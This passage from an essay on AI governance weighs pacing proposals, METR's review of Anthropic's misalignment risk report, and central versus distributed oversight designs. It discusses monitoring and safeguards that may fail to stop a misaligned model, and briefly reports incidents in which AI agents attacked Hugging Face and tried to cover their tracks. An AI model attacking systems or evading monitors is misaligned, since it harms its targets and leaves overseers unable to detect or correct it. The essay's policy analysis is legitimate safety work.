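2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with governments' help where the law stands in the way.
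3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify them.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. The second has a long-standing antitrust problem, because competitors who agree to hold back a product can look like a cartel. *Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier proposal, called for every developer to pause certain work whenever one developer's model failed a set of safety tests, and it named antitrust law as a major obstacle.

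Amodei thinks a pause would have achieved little in 2023, when models were too weak to show the failures that matter. Studying alignment then would have been like studying human psychology in bacteria. Current models do show such failures, so Amodei believes that even one or two extra years, well used, could greatly reduce the risk. But Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a complete halt "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first.

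The November essay also outlines a law covering risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI systems that improve AI, and pacing in general. Anthropic has voluntarily started on some of this. Lotz reports that it delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure its weights and improve its alignment. It will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using that model to improve later ones.

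These steps are small compared with the aim. Gaining one year would take almost nine six-week delays. If Anthropic trained four frontier models a year, the 14-day rule would keep its newest model out of capabilities research for 56 days a year, or 15% of the time, and researchers could keep using the previous model meanwhile. A company that slows down alone also gives its rivals time to catch up or pull ahead, which is why Amodei wants governments to bind every company.

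### What a pacing rule has to measure

Amodei's plan would limit AI progress so that safety work can catch up. It assumes that an overseer can tell whether companies keep their promises, how much progress they are making, and when safety work has caught up. Promises are the easiest to check, at least for an evaluator with a staff pass and access to the logs. Limiting progress also requires an agreed way to measure it.

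Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much of a company's AI research is done by AI, how well the company oversees its agents, and how it divides its compute. Anthropic estimates that Claude, under human supervision, led 26% of the company's research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

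All three numbers would be useful to an overseer, but none shows whether a model is aligned. A company could leave most research to people, watch every agent and spend little compute on new capabilities, and still train a model with bad aims. Progress is also becoming harder to track, as Kinniment and colleagues found for the skills that matter most in AI research. A rule that let companies speed up again "when alignment has caught up" would therefore depend on measuring alignment, which is harder to measure than any of the other quantities.

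Some critics object to who is making the proposal. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself, and notes that Anthropic is currently winning the race it wants to slow. Sam Altman and Elon Musk, who run two of Anthropic's main competitors, both responded favourably to the proposal. Their response makes it harder to dismiss the proposal as a trick to protect Anthropic's lead, but it doesn't settle who should enforce the limits.

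Amodei holds that the size of the risk depends on the choices people make, and that the right choices can make it very small. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) calls this a theory of safety through "operational excellence" and makes the deeper objection that Amodei asserts it without arguing for it. But Mowshowitz grants that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, apart from their economic and social effects.

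### Low risk from limited models

In October 2026, METR published a review of part of Anthropic's case for safety. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, assessed the chance that misalignment in the company's models as of 15 July would lead to a catastrophe, and rated the risk low. The previous report, in February, had rated it very low, and Anthropic said that the evidence might still support that rating. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) had called the risk for models from the summer of 2025 "very low, but not fully negligible".

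In its August argument, Anthropic first claims that its models probably can't do much serious harm without someone noticing. It then argues that the misalignment it knows about would do little damage, and that severe, undetected misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere is very unlikely. If a model did have such misalignment, though, Anthropic considers it only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe.

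Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, tentatively agreed that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would expect.

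The review was fairly light and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but removed nothing from it. Closer access might have raised or lowered the reviewers' confidence in the safeguards.

Suppose that a catastrophe requires a model that can cause one, would try to, and would get past the safeguards. Multiplying the chances of these three conditions gives the overall risk. If the risk is low, it matters which condition is unlikely, because the three chances change differently as models improve. The figures below are assumptions, meant only to show how the risk changes.

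| Case | Able to | Would try | Safeguards fail | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited model | 1% | 10% | 50% | 0.05% |
| Strong model, same alignment and safeguards | 80% | 10% | 50% | 4% |
| Strong model, alignment and safeguards ten times better | 80% | 1% | 5% | 0.04% |

In the first case the risk is low, although alignment and safeguards are both mediocre. With the same alignment and safeguards, the risk from a strong model is 80 times higher. The real increase could be greater, because a stronger model may also be better at defeating safeguards. METR's finding is therefore reassuring about July 2026, but it gives no reason to expect that Anthropic could safely run a much more capable model with the methods it had then. Anthropic lists among the report's limitations the possibility that capabilities and behaviour will change suddenly as models grow.

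### Can the methods improve fast enough?

Catastrophists made much the same point in their first replies to Belrose and Pope. *Some quick thoughts on “AI is easy to control”* argues that evidence from controlling systems weaker than people doesn't readily transfer to stronger ones. An AI might also learn exactly what humans value without adopting those values. *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”* adds that scientists' first theories have often failed under this kind of stress, and that nobody can "retrain, and try again" after a fatal mistake.

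The two sides may disagree partly because they have different systems in mind. One commenter on *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* was very optimistic about language models not much smarter than the smartest people, and worried mainly about far smarter systems. Another replied that success with the first kind should justify considerable optimism about the second, because people who can safely use human-level AI could use it to help control the next generation, which could help control the one after that.

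The optimists' main answer is that methods of control improve along with AI systems. LeCun points out that new technologies have always provoked countermeasures. Amodei expects well-made AI to be among the best defences against AI that others build carelessly or misuse. Some methods have improved quickly, including formal verification and tools that translate a model's internal activity into words.

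But the methods have to improve fast enough. Suppose the damage a misaligned model could do doubles every year, while better methods halve the chance of it every 18 months. After six years the potential damage is 64 times greater and the chance 16 times smaller, so the expected harm has quadrupled. If companies slowed down so that the potential damage doubled only every two years, it would be eight times greater after six years, and the expected harm would have halved. Amodei's plan relies on this logic, and in it he concedes to the catastrophists that, at the present pace, safety work is not keeping up.

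The calculation assumes that methods improve smoothly, but some may stop working at a certain level of capability. For example, reading a model's written reasoning helps much less once the model can reason without writing. UK AISI names steps that developers could take now, such as preserving the sources of evidence they still have and investing in newer methods as fallbacks.

Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. To stop in time, the company would have to recognise the danger before a failure proved it, and METR's reviewers were not confident that Anthropic could do so with its methods.

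## Does oversight need a centre at all?

Amodei's plan and MIRI's treaty would both keep the most capable AI in a few supervised places. Some critics think such central oversight will always be weak but don't expect a catastrophe to follow. Most of them would rather govern what people do with AI than who has it.

### Control where people use AI

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out the best-known version of this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades and stayed under human control. They accept that AI will keep getting more capable, but argue that a capable system is dangerous only if it also gains power. They also argue that people can limit how much power they give it. For example, a company can let an agent see only the files it needs and make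 its actions reversible.

In "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that a model's developer can prevent most misuse, because the model often lacks the context. A model asked to write a persuasive email can't tell whether the request comes from a marketer or a fraudster, so refusing would fail honest customers and complying may help a criminal. A filter on the recipient's side can catch a fraudulent email whoever wrote it.

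Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want governments to invest in resilience, a society's capacity to absorb a shock and keep working. Their list includes early-warning systems, protection for whistleblowers, more technical staff in government and AI tools for defenders. They also favour open models and several regulators instead of one, though they admit that both could make a superintelligence harder to control. They oppose "nonproliferation", which means keeping powerful AI in few hands through policies such as licensing and bans on open weights. Such policies become harder to enforce as training gets cheaper, and a society that relies on them may have few other defences if a model leaks.

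The argument depends on the prediction that organisations will be slow to trust AI with important work. Factories gained little from electricity until owners redesigned them around it, nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station opened. An AI tool for detecting sepsis did well in its developer's tests, then missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. If failures like this make organisations cautious, regulators will have time to learn.

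The essay also predicts that market forces will push companies to control their AI, because unreliable products lose money. Among self-driving car companies, Waymo was cautious and did well, while the more aggressive Cruise lost its licence and fell behind.

In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (September 2026), Kapoor and Narayanan conceded that they had been too confident that AI companies would take basic precautions, had underestimated how fast AI's cyber skills could improve, and had paid too little attention to risks during development and testing. The last concession damages their case most, because rules on how banks and hospitals use AI do nothing about an agent that attacks someone before the agent is released.

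They still think that known control methods would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. They also note that the agents in recent incidents were bad at covering their tracks and far from able to cause serious harm, which fits their expectation that danger will grow gradually. This is somewhat reassuring, but the public only knows about the incidents that someone detected.

The evidence on adoption is mixed. More than a billion people now use AI, but the essay puts more weight on how much they use it. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, yet it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours. AI companies have adopted it much faster. Anthropic estimates that Claude already leads about a quarter of the company's research and development.

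*What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026) defends the framework only "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a plan to test regularly for one. In the first results, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that AI agents had written.

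Other predictions remain open. The 2025 essay predicts that AI will not do much better than trained people at forecasting political events or persuading people to act against their own interests. *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor, 2025) predicts that AI will remain unsuitable for work that demands very high reliability through at least 2029.

### Is there anything separate to govern?

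Mueller's *It's just distributed computing* makes a more radical objection, arguing that "AI" is a label for many uses of machine learning that all run on the same worldwide system of computers. Mueller's *Rethinking AI Governance* (2024) divides this system into devices, networks, data and software. A regulator would have to govern all four to govern AI as a whole. A 2025 version of Mueller's argument concludes that many proposals are infeasible or involve "extraordinary centralizations of power" that could backfire on their supporters.

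This view implies that AI will stay too entangled with ordinary computing for an overseer to single out. So far, that is wrong about frontier training, which takes large data centres that an overseer can find. It is much closer to the truth for small models, which people can run on office computers.

Cihon and colleagues also have a good answer to the problem of defining AI. "Energy" and "the environment" have no exact boundaries, but governments have ministries for both. An overseer doesn't need a perfect definition of AI if it can list the companies or data centres it is responsible for.

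### Private certifiers

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, thinks absolute control of AI is unattainable and aims for "a modicum of order". Under this proposal, the government would authorise and oversee several private bodies, which would check whether developers meet a high standard of care. Joining would be voluntary, but developers that joined would gain protection from lawsuits over harm that customers cause by misusing their models.

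Ball argues that a central government regulator would adapt too slowly and would be a poor choice for reasons of political economy. A common worry of this kind is regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. Competing certifiers could try different methods and standards, and the government could see which worked.

The bargain depends on developers fearing lawsuits. A company that expects to pay $5 million a year in damages won't spend $20 million on certification. The most careless developer might also be the least likely to join.

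Ball predicted that limits based on a model's properties would soon be out of date, and proposed regulating companies instead. The Claude models that advanced the frontier with less than 10^26 operations support his prediction. California's SB 27 takes a similar approach to the one he proposed.

The prediction that private bodies can do the checking has less support. METR, Apollo Research and others now work inside AI companies, and the White House accord relies on outside auditors. But Görgen (2026) points out in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* that the accord names no public authority to receive reports or impose sanctions. The United States therefore has something like Ball's private bodies, but without the government supervision that was supposed to keep them honest.

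Whether several overseers are safer than one depends on how many of them must approve a model. Suppose each body wrongly approves 5% of dangerous models, and the bodies make independent mistakes. If a developer needs approval from all of five bodies, about one dangerous model in 3 million gets through. If it can try them in turn until one says yes, 23% get through, compared with 5% under a single regulator. Ball's proposal therefore needs the safeguards it includes against such a race to the bottom.

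### What earlier institutions suggest

Cihon and colleagues studied the history of international bodies and found two considerations in favour of a centre, three against and two that depend on its design.

| Consideration | Favours | Historical case |
|---|---|---|
| Political power | A centre | Environmental treaties avoid trade measures for fear of clashing with the World Trade Organization (WTO) |
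| Efficiency and participation | A centre | Hundreds of environmental agreements, each with its own meetings and reports, strain countries' resources |
| Speed | Many bodies | The Kyoto Protocol on climate change took three years to negotiate and eight more to enter into force |
| Brittleness | Many bodies | The International Labour Organization struggled to reform itself in the 1990s |
| Wide membership or strict rules | Many bodies | Negotiators weakened the 2015 Paris climate agreement so that the United States could join |
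| Choice of forum | Depends on design | Rich countries moved talks on intellectual property to bodies that suited them, but campaigners won a landmine ban by leaving a stalled forum |
| Coordination | Depends on design | Separate trade agreements merged into the WTO, but only after decades |

Without a centre, bodies can work against each other. From 1987, the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, encouraged the use of HFCs as substitutes for ozone-destroying chemicals. HFCs are powerful greenhouse gases, so one environmental treaty was making another's goals harder to meet, and governments took almost three decades to agree on a correction.

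A centre can be slow because more members have to agree. In 1947, 19 countries negotiated a 26% cut in tariffs in eight months. In the round of talks that began in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months to agree on a 38% cut. Cihon and colleagues expect AI talks to be especially slow, because a few states have much more at stake and know much more about the technology than the rest.

The choice between wide membership and strict rules is already visible. Britain wants the whole G20 to support its Manchester Compact, which so far binds nobody. MIRI's draft treaty is very strict, but would start with two members.

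Capture can happen whether oversight is run by one body or many. A single body gives lobbyists one target, and critics accused the World Health Organization of giving in to corporate influence during the 2009 flu pandemic. But when there are many bodies, a rich company can send people to every meeting, which a small charity can't do.

These cases show how each problem can arise, but not how often it does. Cihon and colleagues conclude that a badly designed centre could be worse than none, since it might block better efforts for years. They recommend watching whether the existing bodies start to coordinate by themselves before creating a new one.

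### Putting everything in one place

A central system has a single point of failure if one mistake, leak or corrupt leader can disable all of it. Computer worms spread so widely in the 2000s because so many computers ran Microsoft Windows. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a similar weakness if licensing leaves the world with only a few AI models, because a flaw in one would affect every product built on it.

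Narayanan and Kapoor are more worried about power. Defending against a superintelligence calls for central control, which conflicts with the need to spread power widely as a defence against people who use AI to dominate others. They call this tension "inescapable". They also don't think governments should restrict people's freedom based on beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

Having no public overseer doesn't spread power either. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, complains that a handful of executives and officials are making the decisions in private, without political accountability. Austin cites polling in which 57% of Americans want immediate federal regulation and 63% want a pause to let safeguards catch up. Leaving the companies alone is therefore controversial too.

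The most centralised option is for a state to build advanced AI itself. In 2024 a US congressional commission called for a programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI is AI that matches or exceeds people at every cognitive task. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) considers how to make such a project safer, without endorsing it.

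A single project would simplify all four oversight tasks within one country. The government would know where the frontier models were, because it would be building them. It might also use the Defense Production Act to claim most of the available chips, leaving private companies unable to compete. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act allows this. State security services could protect the weights better than a company can.

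The project would also be easier to abuse, because whoever ran it would control both the most powerful AI and the people meant to check it. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a board of technical experts with legal authority from Congress to block the training of new models, separate teams for audit and risk, and a way for staff to trigger an emergency pause. The project would also prepare plans for crises, including an attempt by insiders to seize power. Most of these checks are inside the government, so they would be weakest against a president determined to ignore them. The project would do nothing to stop other countries from building powerful AI, and might alarm them into racing.

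### When one failure is enough

Resilience works best when a society can recover from a failure and learn from it. After the "flash crash" of 2010, when share prices plunged within minutes and then recovered, regulators introduced new rules that automatically halt trading.

Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) considers technologies that would not allow this. He compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but there may be a black one, an invention that by default destroys the civilisation that makes it. His example is a world in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from simple materials. Among millions of people, a few would use it, and society would need extremely effective policing and global cooperation to survive.

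Ordinary defences might not be enough. Suppose that a million people have a model that could help them cause a catastrophe, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of doing so in a given year. The chance of at least one catastrophe that year is 63%. If better defences stop half of the attempts, the chance is still 39%. Defences would have to stop 99% of attempts to bring it down to 1%.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that AI doesn't create most of these dangers. Information about biological weapons is already on the internet, so governments should restrict the materials and equipment, which would work against terrorists with or without AI. This is sensible, and they are right that governments spend too little on preventing pandemics. But if AI greatly increases the number of people who could succeed, the defences have to improve by as much before the models are released.

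They also advise policymakers to pursue open releases cautiously and be ready to change course. But if a model that people had already downloaded could do irreversible harm, changing course would come too late.

A centre powerful enough to prevent every catastrophe of the kind Bostrom describes might itself do irreversible harm, for example by becoming a dictatorship that nobody could remove. His argument also shows only what would follow if a black ball exists, not that AI is one. It best supports central control of the few capabilities that could cause harm on that scale, and gives very little support to central control of everything else.

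### Sharing out the work

Several proposals keep central oversight for frontier developers and leave the rest to others. Wills, in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, bases his proposal on bank supervision. Bank supervisors can read internal documents, interview staff and require changes without waiting for a new law. An AI supervisor would have similar powers over companies that train models above a compute threshold. At first it might only spread good safety practices among them, but if it found a serious danger it could delay a release or revoke a licence.

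This discretion lets the supervisor keep up with the technology but leaves room for arbitrary decisions. Wills also warns that supervisors may become too deferential to companies that can pay far higher salaries, and that hackers will want the secrets supervisors collect. A spending test like SB 27's would suit the supervisor better than a compute threshold.

Independent auditors could do much of the detailed checking. But Krywko explains in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that nobody has agreed what a rigorous AI audit involves. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none, and that auditors mainly need access to people. However, auditors who work beside those people may befriend them and find it harder to criticise them.

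An independent body could set the missing standards. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed creating one to test advanced models before release. The idea came from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that oversees American stockbrokers. In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, Gadinis (2026) prefers independent standards and audits to a regulator that the White House controls. That would make political abuse harder, but an auditor can't order a company to stop.

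Existing regulators could handle particular uses of AI, as they already do for medical devices and aircraft. They know their own fields, and a mistake by one need not affect the others. Internationally, *Network architecture for global AI policy* (Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues, 2025) likewise favours a network of bodies over a single one, arguing that only a network can respond to the pace of AI.

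The table shows who would do each task under these designs. "Centre" means a public body with authority over many developers, except in the last row, where it means the state project itself.

| Design | Find | Judge | Watch | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resilience, with a regulator for each use | Nobody | Regulators, for each use | Organisations that use AI | Regulators, for each use |
| Ball's private certifiers | Nobody, as joining is optional | Certifiers | Certifiers | Developers |
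| Company-hired auditors | Nobody | Companies and auditors | Companies and auditors | Companies |
| Wills's supervisor | Centre | Centre | Centre, through companies' records | Centre |
| Supervisor, auditors and regulators for each use | Centre | Auditors, with the centre checking | Companies and regulators | Centre for models, regulators for uses |
| Single state project | Centre | Centre | Centre | Centre |

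Auditors and certifiers can assess and monitor a willing developer, but finding an unwilling one and making it stop requires legal power. The fifth design therefore gives those two tasks to a centre and distributes most of the others. The centre would still have no power over developers abroad or copies of models that people have already downloaded. A country would have to rely on the regulators for each use of AI, and on its own resilience, to deal with those.
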